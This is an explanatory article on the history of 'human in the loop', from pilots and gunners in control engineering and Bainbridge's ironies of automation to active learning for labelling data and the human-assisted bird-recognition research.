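# Human in the loop, from correcting machine-learning models to overseeing automated decisions

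## What the phrase meant before machine learning

A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in an otherwise automatic system. The phrase covers jobs with little in common. A hospital radiologist marks a few thousand old chest scans "tumour" or "no tumour", and a computer program learns from her answers to find tumours by itself. A loan officer at a bank reviews an application that a program has recommended refusing, and either approves the refusal or overturns it. The radiologist's job is to make the program more accurate, and the better she does it, the less her help will be needed. The loan officer is there to protect the applicant, since the refusal may be wrong and the bank wants, or the law requires, somebody to catch the mistake before it takes effect and to answer for the outcome.

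The radiologist is a human in the loop in the training sense, a person who supplies or corrects data to make a model more accurate. The loan officer fits the decision sense, a person who takes part in, reviews or can stop a particular decision of a system in use. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) uses the decision sense when it describes human-in-the-loop approaches as real-time oversight that lets people "monitor, control, and intervene when needed".

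Engineers used the phrase before it was used in machine learning or law, and were writing about a "man in the loop" by the 1960s. In control engineering, the human in the loop is an operator who forms one element of a literal feedback loop, such as a pilot steering an aircraft. This earlier usage is one reason to doubt the common account that the phrase passed from machine learning into law.

### A few terms

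In machine learning, a model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The radiologist's program is a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories. Her answer on each scan is a label, and she is a labeller. During training, the program adjusts its internal numbers until most of its guesses match the labels. Deployment begins when the hospital runs the finished program on new patients. The loan officer is a reviewer, who checks, approves or overrides the output of a deployed system.

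Developers measure accuracy on held-out examples, which are labelled but not used in training, because a program can do well on its training scans simply by memorising them. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 labelled scans and trains the program on 800. If the program is right on 180 of the other 200, its accuracy is 90 per cent. After the program is trained on the radiologist's next batch of labels, testing it again on the same 200 scans will show how much those labels helped. The loan officer's contribution is harder to measure because the bank can't readily tell which refusals were mistakes, since the rejected applicants never had a loan to repay.

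The feedback loop is an older idea. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the temperature someone has set, and turns the heating up or down. The heating changes the temperature, which the thermostat then measures again, so the effect of each action informs the next. If a person with a thermometer adjusts the heating instead, that person becomes part of the feedback loop.

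### Gunners and pilots as parts of a circuit

Much of the early interest in the human operator came from gunnery. *The Human Operator in Control Systems* (Bekey, 1969) traces research on human tracking to the problem of controlling tank turrets and anti-aircraft fire in the Second World War. Before the war, the prospects for describing the operator mathematically had looked poor. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974), a review for a NATO research body, quotes an early report to the Aeronautical Research Committee that attributed the difficulty to the pilot's adaptability. The pilot might seem to follow one law in one machine but would change it, perhaps without noticing, in the next.

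War made the need urgent, because new weapons worked only with a human operator and their designers needed figures for the operator as well as the motor. McRuer and Krendel name Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer in England, as the pioneer of this work. Tustin studied "layers", the soldiers who aim a gun, as they worked a power-driven mounting, and looked for a law connecting their hand movements to the aiming error. He hoped the relation would be roughly linear, with twice the error producing twice the response, because the existing theory of automatic machinery would then apply to the operator too.

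By the 1960s the phrase was ordinary engineering English. In July 1967 NASA published a series of sixteen handbooks on flight control for space vehicles, the tenth titled "Man in the Loop". Its author, Smith (1967), uses the phrase without defining it in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, writing that early aircraft were "unstable without man in the loop". Two years later, Bekey instead calls man "an element in a control system", which means the same thing.

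Similar wording goes back at least another decade. *Some experimentation on the tie-in of the human operator* (Bennett, 1957), a paper for a computer conference that December, refers in its full title to the tie-in of the operator "to the control loop" of an airborne navigational computer. This is the earliest example found so far, but it may not be the first. McRuer and Krendel remark that most of the work in this field went into government reports and university theses, which could easily contain an older one.

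### What the operator does: compensatory tracking

The central task in this research is compensatory tracking. A display shows a fixed line and a moving line, and the gap between them shows the error, which is the difference between where the system should be (the target) and where it is (the output). The operator moves a stick to close the gap. The stick drives a machine, which engineers call the controlled element, and the machine's output changes. Meanwhile, the target moves along a path that looks random so that the operator can't learn it. The operator responds to the new error, which the display shows without ever showing the target or the output separately.

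Real piloting is seldom this simple. Smith notes that an operator who can see the target and the output as well as the error begins to anticipate, and sometimes corrects an error before it occurs. He also describes pilots who act as if pre-programmed. For example, a pilot who notices that his airspeed has fallen below a critical value will add power and dive, even at low altitude, and deal with the altitude afterwards. Compensatory tracking excludes both kinds of behaviour. This makes it artificial, but it gave engineers behaviour regular enough to describe with an equation.

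McRuer and Krendel build the equation from recordings of people controlling six different machines. In one, the stick set the speed at which the output moved, and the pilot's stick movements looked like a scaled copy of the error, about 0.14 seconds late. In another, the stick set the output's position directly, and the operator, here a relatively untrained non-pilot, responded to the error as it accumulated over time, which smoothed it. When the stick set the output's acceleration, the pilot responded to how fast the error was changing, a way of looking ahead. The operator's law therefore changed from machine to machine, as feared in the pre-war report, but the behaviour of operator and machine together hardly changed, because each time the person supplied roughly what the machine lacked.

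### The crossover model

That regularity is the crossover model:

Y_p(jω) · Y_c(jω) ≈ ω_c · e^(−jωτ) / (jω), for ω near ω_c

Any error signal can be treated as a mixture of slow and fast swings, and ω is the frequency of one such swing in radians per second (a full swing to and fro is 2π radians). Y_p describes how much the pilot enlarges or shrinks a swing of that frequency and how far he delays it, and Y_c describes the same for the controlled element. Their product describes the whole path from error to output.

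On the right-hand side, j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to keep track of timing. Dividing by jω makes fast swings smaller than slow ones and delays every swing by a quarter of its cycle. The factor e^(−jωτ) delays a swing by τ seconds without changing its size. The crossover frequency, ω_c, is the frequency at which the output swing is as large as the error swing that caused it. Errors that swing more slowly than this get a strong response and mostly disappear, while much faster ones get hardly any response. An operator who works the stick harder raises ω_c and so corrects a wider range of errors.

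The delay limits how strongly he can correct errors. With τ at 0.14 seconds, he is always responding to the error as it was 0.14 seconds earlier. This is harmless when the error drifts slowly. When the error oscillates once every 0.56 seconds, however, the delay amounts to a quarter of the cycle and the division by jω adds another quarter, so the correction arrives half a cycle late and makes the error larger. If ω_c reaches that frequency, about 11 radians per second, the oscillation sustains itself. McRuer and Krendel state the general limit as τω_c = π/2. A good operator has to keep ω_c some way below this limit.

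The measured delay also depended on the machine. When the pilot had to look ahead to make up for the machine's sluggish response, the delay rose to 0.16 seconds in one case and 0.20 in another. Smith writes that the part of the delay that comes from the senses and nerves alone is normally between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds.

These first demonstrations are rough. McRuer and Krendel took them mostly from a single highly trained pilot and found the delays by sliding one trace along another until they matched by eye, though they later cover many operators with better statistics. Even then, the equation leaves out the part of a person's movements that looks like random noise, which they call the remnant. It also assumes that the operator is practised, attentive and already used to the machine. Smith warns that when a system suddenly changes, its operator may need 15 to 30 seconds to work out how to handle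 it, which can be fatal in an emergency.

In the control sense, success means a small error and a stable loop, both of which an engineer can measure. Fairness and responsibility are not criteria. The man is there because the loop needs something in that position, and a device that did the job better would be a reason to replace him. Smith notes that missiles had developed with no man in the loop.

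### From steering to supervising

In aircraft, by contrast, autopilots took over the work of keeping the machine stable, but the pilot remained. Smith describes the pilot's role as having shifted from a stabilising element to a "systems manager". He explains that a pilot may be on board for some other purpose, such as choosing a target or landing, but once there is by convention in command. To command, the pilot needs enough information to judge what the automatic system is doing and a means of interrupting it. He can't usefully take over a loop he hasn't been following, so he has to monitor it actively, and at that point, Smith reasons, he "may as well be made an essential part of the loop". The pilot can therefore end up with functions that a machine would have performed efficiently.

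This short passage in a technical handbook already contains much of what "human in the loop" means when applied to overseeing automated decisions. Smith's pilot has the authority to stop the machine, and Smith recognizes that this authority is of little use unless the pilot has information and pays continuous attention.

The new role was called supervisory control. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied it in remotely operated vehicles that search for and recover objects on the sea bed. A teleoperator is a machine, equipped with sensors and motors, that a person controls from a distance. A person using direct control steers the machine's every movement. In supervisory control, an onboard computer can act alone for short periods and under restricted conditions, while the person monitors it and occasionally reprograms it or takes over.

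The crossover model suggests one reason to prefer the second arrangement. If the link to the vehicle adds half a second to the operator's own delay of 0.14 seconds, the limit on ω_c falls from 11 radians per second to about 2.5. An operator steering continuously would have to correct errors very gently to avoid oscillation. It is easier to send the vehicle a short plan and let it close the fast loop itself.

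In an experimental system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from the same period, for example, an operator could have a mechanical arm take a nut off a bolt. He guided the arm to the nut, recorded the position, and entered commands to grip, turn half a revolution and pull. If the arm met more than a set force when it pulled, the nut was still on, so the program made the arm let go and turn again. The operator then pressed a button to start the program and watched. He could take back control of the arm at any moment by pulling on the control stick, or halt everything with a stop button.

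*Humanwashing* (2026) reproduces a drawing by Sheridan and colleagues in which a circuit of sensors and motors runs by itself and a longer circuit passes through a person. It suggests that this may be one of the earliest drawings to show a loop, but Smith's older volume has block diagrams captioned "Systems with Man in the Loop". The Sheridan drawing did introduce a new position for the person, whose circuit is added to one that already runs. The tracking systems in Smith's diagrams stop working if the operator is absent.

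Sheridan and Verplank also introduced a ten-level scale of automation, which describes how much of a task the computer does. At level one, the person does everything up to the point of handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level ten, the computer decides whether to act, acts, and decides whether to tell anyone. Levels five and six matter most for later arguments. At level five, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it tells the person what it is about to do, in time for the person to stop it. A supervisor who says nothing therefore blocks the action at level five but permits it at level six. People debating autonomous weapons later described this as the difference between being "in" the loop and "on" the loop.

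Scales of this kind entered official guidance. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, lists levels of automation from high to low. It defines automation as a device independently carrying out a function that a human used to perform, without specifying what the human does next.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, took up that question in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper that became a classic. It mainly covers process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. The paper begins with the designer who regards operators as unreliable and wants to eliminate them. The operator is still left with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for any of them. Usually the operator must still check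 that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't.

Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and they lose that skill without practice. An experienced operator changes the state of a process in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one sends it oscillating around the target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who spends long enough just monitoring becomes an inexperienced one. He will also lack a feel for what the plant is doing. Manual operators would sometimes come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get that feel, but someone who has to step in during an emergency has no time to do so. He also needs to be more skilled than average in an emergency, because the plant is behaving strangely. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand,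 and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have those skills.

Monitoring an automatic system is no easier. Bekey's 1969 survey reprints a table of the relative advantages of men and machines, which lists among man's advantages the ability to "monitor low probability events" too various for an automatic system to cover. But Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. The two claims are compatible up to a point, since recognising a strange event and still being attentive when it comes are different abilities, but a monitor needs both. The same table also records that boredom and fatigue wear people down. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they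 are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control.

*Humanwashing* distinguishes between a control loop and an information loop. It argues that later research on "out-of-the-loop" performance was mainly about operators who had left the information loop, meaning they had lost track of what was going on. Bainbridge's operator leaves the control loop on the day the automation arrives, then gradually leaves the information loop over the following months.

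Her most serious irony would remain even if the operator paid perfect attention. The owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask him to check that it is doing the job well. He can't follow its decisions in real time, since it works faster and weighs more factors than he can. At best he can judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the computer was installed because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to see what standard he should apply. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The loan officer is in much the same position if the bank adopted its program because it predicts defaults better than loan officers do.

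Bainbridge ran no experiments, and some of her evidence is weak. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Her claim that computer help can make performance worse relies on a study presented only orally, in which the operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer just added to their work. Other experiments she reports had mixed results. People controlling a single loop did better by hand, but in a complex cockpit simulator overall performance was better with an autopilot. Her argument about lost skills and inattention doesn't depend on those results, though they are evidence against any simple rule that more automation is worse.

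She suggests that operators could control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that isn't possible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training has to cover general strategies as well as drills. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. The plants that run best may need to spend the most on training their operators, because those operators rarely have to intervene.

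## How active learning chooses the examples a person labels

In active learning, a program selects the examples that a person labels next. If a radiologist is labeling an archive of chest scans, the program sends her the ones whose labels are likely to improve it most. If she took scans at random, many would be clear cases that the program already gets right, and her labels on those would barely change it.

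Active learning aims to reduce the number of examples people must label, since labeling is often the expensive part of building a model. In speech, for example, marking the words in a recording can take ten times as long as the recording itself, and marking every separate sound can take 400 times as long, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech (Settles, 2009, *Active Learning Literature Survey*).

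The labeller is part of a feedback loop, as the gunner was. Her answer changes the model, and the changed model determines what she sees next. Someone who only labels one random batch isn't in a loop. Researchers had other names for the labeller, though. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) calls her a "teacher", and Settles calls her an "oracle". The newer term appears in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025), which describes active learning as "a human-in-the-loop technique".

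### The cycle

Suppose a company is building a spam filter and has 10,000 emails that nobody has labelled. This collection is the pool. The work then goes as follows:

1. A person labels a small starting set, perhaps 20 emails, and the program trains on it.
2. The program gives every email left in the pool a probability of being spam.
3. A query strategy, which is a rule for ranking the pool, picks the most useful email or a small batch.
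4. The labeller marks each one "spam" or "not spam".
5. The new labels join the training set, and the program trains again.
6. The developers test the result on held-out emails. If accuracy is still rising they return to step 2, and if it has levelled off they stop.

*Op-Fed* (2025) followed this pattern to label sentences from the transcripts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. Human annotators labelled a random sample first and then the batches that the program selected. After each round, the researchers recorded performance on a held-out test set.

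Many projects stop earlier because the money runs out. In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build language-processing systems and collected details of 33 recent active-learning projects with human annotators. Work ended when the budget ran out in 39 per cent of these projects, and after a test on labelled examples held out from training in 30 per cent.

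Somebody has to label a separate random set of emails for the held-out test, because the emails that the program selected aren't a random sample of the company's mail. Lewis and Gale left this as an open problem. They thought the most important practical questions were how the teacher would know when to stop and which version of the classifier to keep.

Some early programs made up their own examples instead of choosing real ones from a pool, but this worked badly with human labellers. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which a program learning to read handwriting generated images for people to identify. Many of the images contained no recognisable character, only hybrids of several.

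### Three measures of uncertainty

The simplest query strategy is uncertainty sampling, which picks the example whose label the model predicts with least certainty. There are three common ways to measure this. Write P(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to label y for example x, and let ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ be its most likely and second most likely labels:

Least confidence: LC(x) = 1 − P(ŷ₁ | x)

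Margin: M(x) = P(ŷ₁ | x) − P(ŷ₂ | x)

Entropy: H(x) = −Σ P(y | x) · log₂ P(y | x), summed over all the labels y

The labeller gets the example with the highest least-confidence score, the smallest margin or the highest entropy, depending on the strategy. Entropy is in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Three emails from the pool might score like this:

| Probability of spam | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
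|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

For the email scored 0.08, the other label has probability 0.92, so its entropy is −0.08 · log₂ 0.08 − 0.92 · log₂ 0.92, which is about 0.29 + 0.11 = 0.40. The email scored 0.52 is the most uncertain by every measure, so it goes to the labeller.

With two labels the measures always agree, since each picks the email whose probability is closest to 0.5, but with three they can differ. Suppose the program sorts mail into work, personal and spam, and gives one email the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and another 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The margin strategy picks the first email, because its two leading labels are almost tied. The entropy strategy picks the second, which has an entropy of 1.54 bits against 1.07 for the first, because all three labels are plausible.

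All three measures rely on the model's own probabilities, which may be badly wrong. If the filter gives a genuine invoice a 0.97 chance of being spam, uncertainty sampling will leave the invoice in the pool and the mistake uncorrected. Lewis and Gale acknowledged that a single classifier tends to underestimate its true uncertainty.

To get round this, query by committee trains several different models on the same labels. Each model votes on every example in the pool, and the labeller gets the one with the most evenly split vote. A simplified version of the radiologist's task shows why this can save so many labels. In this version, a lump on a scan is a tumour exactly when it is wider than some unknown width, and there are 1,000 unlabelled scans, ordered by width. Models that fit the labels so far can disagree only about scans between the widest known harmless lump and the narrowest known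 tumour. The radiologist halves that range by labelling the scan in the middle of it. Ten labels are enough to find the boundary, which determines the other 990.

In general, reducing the error rate to ε in this task requires labelling a number of examples proportional to 1/ε if they are chosen at random, but only about log(1/ε) if they are chosen well. Theorists have proved a similar reduction for query by committee. The proof assumes that some rule classifies every example perfectly and that the labeller never makes a mistake, which Lewis and Gale thought problematic for real tasks. In the scan example, one wrong answer at the midpoint sends the rest of the search into the wrong half.

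### Lewis and Gale's newswire experiment

David Lewis and William Gale, at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested uncertainty sampling on the titles of 371,454 Associated Press news items from 1988 to early 1993. They put 319,463 titles in the training pool and kept 51,991 for testing. The program had to recognise ten subjects, one at a time. All were rare, and the most common, "hostages", applied to about one title in 200.

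Each run began with three titles that belonged to the subject. In each of 249 rounds, the program then picked four more titles to be labelled, two with a probability of belonging to the subject just above 0.5 and two just below, and trained again. Each run used 999 labelled titles in total. Lewis and Gale did ten runs per subject, each with different starting titles. They compared the results with random sampling and with relevance sampling, which picks the titles most likely to belong to the subject.

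The program looked up each label as it needed it, using keywords that the news agency had already attached to its stories, so no teacher took part in the experiment. The keywords were untidy. The "bonds" subject included stories about savings bonds, the civil-rights leader Julian Bond and an ornithologist named James Bond.

Overall accuracy would have been a poor measure, since a program that always answered "no" would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Lewis and Gale used the F score instead:

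F = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P, precision, is the share of the titles the program picks that belong to the subject, and R, recall, is the share of the subject's titles that the program picks. A perfect program has an F of 1. On "burma", 999 titles chosen by uncertainty gave an average F of 0.653, against 0.201 for the same number chosen by relevance. On "quayle", the figures were 0.386 and 0.140. Every method did poorly on one subject, "tickertalk".

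The paper became known for its claim that uncertainty sampling cut the labels needed by "as much as 500-fold", which was the best case. More typically, fewer than 1,000 chosen titles did as well as 100,000 or more random ones. Much of the saving came from the subjects being rare. Only 470 of the 319,463 training titles were about "bonds", so 1,000 random titles would contain one or two of them on average, too few for a program to learn much about the subject.

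Lewis and Gale had another reason to be cautious about the comparison. On six of the ten subjects, the 999 chosen titles produced a better classifier than all 319,463 titles together. More labels shouldn't make a classifier worse, so they concluded that their training method handled large sets badly, probably by keeping too many words as clues. This would make the random samples of 100,000 titles look weaker than they were. The results also varied from run to run, and if the three starting titles weren't typical of the subject, the program could take a long time to find more examples.

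### Accuracy per label

Researchers usually present results like these as a learning curve, with the number of labels on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A strategy does better than random choice if its curve is higher for most of its length. Settles gives an example in which the task is to tell baseball posts from hockey posts in a collection of 2,000. After 30 labels, uncertainty sampling reached an accuracy of 0.810 and random sampling 0.730, averaged over ten test splits.

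He also gives a more striking example, with 400 points in two overlapping clouds. A model trained on 30 random points classified 70 per cent of the rest correctly, and one trained on 30 points chosen by active learning classified 90 per cent correctly. The example only illustrates how the method works. A line halfway between the clouds would be right about 98 per cent of the time, so the random sample was unlucky.

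The comparison needs repeating because of this kind of luck. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, treats repeated random baselines as the minimum standard, and notes that the reported performance of random sampling has differed by as much as 13 per cent between studies with the same data and settings. A gain over one random run could therefore be due to chance. The review recommends summarising the whole curve, for example by dividing the number of labels a strategy needs by the number random sampling needs, where 1.0 means the strategy saved no labels.

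When people label examples to train a model, success is measured as the gain in accuracy per label. The experiment records only whether the model's output matches the label on each test email, not how an error affects the sender or recipient, so a lost job offer counts the same as a lost advertisement. The labeller can't recover the job offer either, because she has usually finished before the filter handles anyone's mail.

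After deployment, the company could also use the same uncertainty scores to choose emails for an employee to review rather than label. It could hold back every email that scored near 0.5 until the employee had checked it.

### Correcting a model while watching it

In interactive machine learning, the person chooses what to label. Fails and Olsen (2003), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed that users train a classifier, look at its output and correct it. Their tool, Crayons, worked like a painting program and was for people who wanted to build camera-based interfaces but knew little about image processing. To make a skin detector, a user painted a few strokes over a hand and a few over the background, and Crayons coloured in the rest of the picture to match. If it labelled part of the hand as background, the user painted more skin there. The retrained classifier might then label some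 of the background as skin, and the user corrected that too. After a few rounds, the user had a working classifier.

The usual process was much slower. In a project that began in 1998, the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues grouped proteins by structure for a team of biochemists. The biochemists commented on each grouping at a meeting, and the computer scientists brought a new one to the next meeting. The computer scientists later developed methods that let people look through many alternative groupings in one sitting.

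A user of Crayons can catch a mistake that uncertainty sampling would miss. If the program classifies a thumb as background with high confidence, the thumb's pixels have low uncertainty scores, but the user can see that the thumb is the wrong colour. But Crayons gave users no guidance about which pixels to label or when to stop. *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a thesis from Brigham Young University, added active learning to guide the labelling and an estimate of accuracy to show when it was done. The thesis compared seven techniques in simulations and with real users. Three of them, designed for Crayons, did about as well as the others with far less computation.

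### Skewed samples, outliers and wrong labels

Active learning collects an unrepresentative set of examples by design. If the filter keeps sending borderline emails to the labeller, the labelled set will contain far more of them than ordinary mail does, so the filter's error rate on that set will be a biased estimate of its error rate on ordinary mail. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) analyses this bias and notes that almost all work on active learning for neural networks had ignored it.

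Active learning favours difficult examples, which makes a model's errors look larger than they are. A statistical correction can remove this bias, but using it in training can make a flexible model worse. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that flexible models also partly memorise their training examples, which makes their errors look smaller. The two biases partly cancel, so removing only one may not help.

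Unlike a random sample, the labelled set also favours the model used to select its examples. Settles warns that the labels may be less useful if the developers later switch to a different kind of model, which happens often as methods improve.

Another problem is outliers. An email consisting of a single garbled line may score exactly 0.5, but its label reveals nothing about the rest of the mail. One remedy is to multiply an example's uncertainty by its average similarity to the rest of the pool:

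score(x) = uncertainty(x) × (average similarity of x to the pool)^β

The developers choose β, and a larger value steers the program more strongly towards typical emails. Choosing emails in batches causes a related problem, because the ten most uncertain emails may all be copies of the same newsletter. This was one reason Lewis and Gale took their titles from both sides of 0.5.

Uncertain examples may also take longer to label. Settles reports that, in an analysis of four data sets with real annotation times, the times varied greatly between examples in some fields. A strategy that ignored this variation could take as many hours of labeling as random choice, even if it needed fewer labels.

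People sometimes label examples wrongly, but most experiments, like Lewis and Gale's, take each label from a file of correct ones or simulate the mistakes. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead had nine or ten hired workers label 3,000 texts from each of three collections. On average, the workers were right about 74 per cent of the time on news articles, 79 per cent on consumer complaints and 56 per cent on film plots. The researchers then used these labels to test eight strategies for choosing examples, including random choice.

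No strategy was best on all three collections. Strategies that sent the same text to several workers tended to beat those that looked for the single best worker to label it. On news articles, however, even the three leading strategies had no statistically significant advantage over random choice. On complaints, Totakura and colleagues write that every method significantly outperformed random choice, but their table gives a p-value of 0.47 for entropy, so a difference that large could easily arise by chance. They averaged only three runs, so the rankings of strategies with similar results may not be reliable.

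### Comparisons with random choice

The largest comparison so far is by Gonsior and colleagues. They planned more than 4.6 million experiments, covering 92 data sets, 28 implementations of query strategies, three kinds of model and six batch sizes. The work took about 3.6 million hours of processor time. Only the strategies based on the margin beat random choice overall. On most data sets the strategies differed by less than 1 per cent, and none did well on all of them.

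This doesn't quite mean that active learning is useless, because Gonsior and colleagues averaged performance over the whole learning curve. Most of the gain comes early, so a clear lead after 30 labels can shrink to very little in the average. They also scored missing runs as zero, which counted against strategies that were slow or crashed. Their results do help explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. The ranking of strategies varied greatly between small random subsets of their experiments and became stable only at around 4,000 experiments, which is more than many published comparisons include. Two implementations of the same strategy could also give quite different results.

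Studies from 2026 also find the largest gains when labels are few. In *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), the better strategies had modest but consistent early leads on image benchmarks, and results converged as the labelled set grew. On one collection of tabular data, though, random choice still performed worse at the end.

*When, Where, How* (2026) tests active learning with tabular foundation models. These models are already trained and take a new table's labelled rows as part of their input, so they need no retraining as labels are added. The paper measures performance by Cohen's κ, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. With one such model, the best early strategy beat random choice by up to 0.069 at 30 labels, and its lead then shrank. In a separate test on eight data sets, another strategy kept 84.5 per cent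 of the full performance with a tenth of the labels, and beat random choice on all eight.

Sometimes the gain is much larger. In *Learning Without Training* (2026), a method that groups similar documents before picking which to label reached 87.3 per cent accuracy with 51 labels. Ten trials that labelled 51 documents chosen at random averaged 70.2 per cent. Both approaches classified the remaining documents the same way, so the difference comes from the choice of documents to label.

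Active learning can lose its advantage over random choice when a model learns from patterns in the unlabelled pool as well as from the labels. *Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools* (2025) cites seven studies of such models in which strategies designed for models that learn only from labels did not reliably beat random choice, though it names one strategy, EPIG, that did.

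Language models have already learned a great deal from their earlier training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studies training a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and finds little or no benefit from selecting the pairs actively. It covers only one selection strategy and models of up to 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Still, the result fits the general pattern that choosing examples carefully helps most when the model has learned little about the task and a random sample would miss something important, as with Lewis and Gale's rare subjects.

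People who use active learning are happier with it than the benchmarks might suggest. In the survey by Romberg and colleagues, respondents considered 91 per cent of the 33 projects successful and thought active learning had been effective in 67 per cent. The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, since the researchers emailed 601 people who had published on active learning to recruit participants. Few projects are likely to have labelled a second, random set to measure what the method saved, because that would add the work active learning is meant to avoid.

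## Bird recognition and paid labelling after 2010

People had been labelling data in loops for years before machine-learning researchers commonly called them humans in the loop. In 2010 a group from the University of California, San Diego, and the California Institute of Technology used the phrase in the title of a paper, *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop*. It describes a program that identifies a bird by asking questions of a person who can't identify it alone. A few years later CrowdFlower, a company that sold data labelling, used the phrase to advertise its services.

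The phrase caught on first among vision researchers. By January 2014 the Brown CS Blog (2014) was using it for a family of techniques. Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014), in *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*, a longer account of the bird project, wrote that human-in-the-loop methods had seen "a strong resurgence in popularity", though this may have been an insider's view. Razeghi and Qiu (2019), in *Object Recognition with Human in the Loop Intelligent Frameworks*, called the 2010 paper a pioneer but still considered the literature fairly limited.

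### Twenty questions about a bird

Few people can tell a finch from a bunting, but almost anyone can find a bird's head and say what colour it is. In 2010, a computer program could store descriptions of 200 species but was bad at picking out a striped breast in a photograph. Steve Branson and six colleagues therefore had the person and the program play a version of Twenty Questions.

The program first analyses the photo and gives each species a probability. It then asks the user something simple, such as whether the belly is white. The user answers and marks the answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The program revises its probabilities, picks another question and carries on until the user recognises the bird or the questions run out. It revises the probabilities by this rule:

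P(c | x, U) ∝ P(U | c) · P(c | x)

Here c is a species, x is the photo and U is the set of answers so far. P(c | x) comes from computer vision. P(U | c) is the chance that people looking at a bird of species c would give those answers. The researchers estimated it from the answers of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. A species therefore gets a high probability only if both the photo and the answers support it.

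To choose a question, the program works out how much each one would reduce its uncertainty on average. This is the expected information gain:

IG(q) = H(c | x, U) − Σ P(u | x, U) · H(c | x, U, u), summed over the possible answers u

H is the entropy of the species probabilities. One form of uncertainty sampling uses the same quantity to choose examples. But here the user wants to identify a particular bird, so the example is fixed and the program chooses what to ask about it.

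Suppose only four species are left. A has a yellow belly and a crest, B has a yellow belly but no crest, and C and D have neither. If users never make mistakes, the gains in bits are:

| Question | All four equally likely | Photo gives A 0.7 and the others 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Is the belly yellow? | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Does it have a crest? | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Without the photo, the belly question is better because it splits the species evenly. Once the photo makes A the most likely species, it is better to ask about the crest, which only A has. If users were wrong about bellies one time in ten, the gain from the belly question in the first column would drop to 0.53, and the program would ask about the crest there too.

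The rule assumes that people's answers depend only on the species, not on the photo. This isn't always true. In one of the failures that Branson and colleagues show, the user answered the belly question wrong because of how the photo was cropped. The bird was a Parakeet Auklet, a seabird with a plain white belly.

### Accuracy and effort on 200 species

The 2010 test used 6,033 photos of 200 species and 25 questions, which covered 288 visual attributes such as a white wing or a spotted belly. According to Hays's lecture slides, *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, computer vision alone was right 19 per cent of the time, users' answers alone 66 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. The program did far better than random guessing, which would be right 0.5 per cent of the time, but users supplied most of the combined accuracy.

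Computer vision cut the average number of questions the user had to answer from 11.11 to 6.43 in a test where the user stopped as soon as the program found the right bird. Hays asks whether that reduction is significant. He also points out that the results assume a perfect verifier, meaning a user who always recognises the right species when it comes up and never accepts a wrong one.

*Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop*, the 2011 follow-up by Wah, Branson and colleagues, notes that the earlier experiments used test photos already cropped to the bird. This helped the vision program, but it had only 15 training photos of each species, according to *Visipedia Tool Ecosystem for Dataset Curation and Annotation*, slides by Belongie, one of the researchers. Wah and colleagues used uncropped photos and let the user click on a part of the bird, such as its head,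 as well as answer yes-or-no questions. They also measured effort in seconds, because a click takes less time than a question about plumage.

By 2014 the program was choosing the question expected to give the most information per second of the user's time. Branson and colleagues tested it on a larger set of 11,788 photos, simulating users from answers and response times they had already collected. Identifying a bird took an average of 42.27 seconds with random questions, 32.52 seconds with questions chosen by information gain, and 20.53 seconds with questions chosen by gain per second. Without computer vision, the best way of choosing questions took 76.66 seconds.

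The program's accuracy also depended on how it handled people's mistakes. Eight yes-or-no questions can in principle separate 256 species, and with flawless answers the program identified all 200 species within about eight questions. With real workers' answers, the same method stayed at around 20 per cent accuracy, because a single inconsistent answer, such as calling a buff bird brown, ruled out the right species for good. Accuracy improved once the program used a model of how people actually answer, which made such an answer count against a species without eliminating it.

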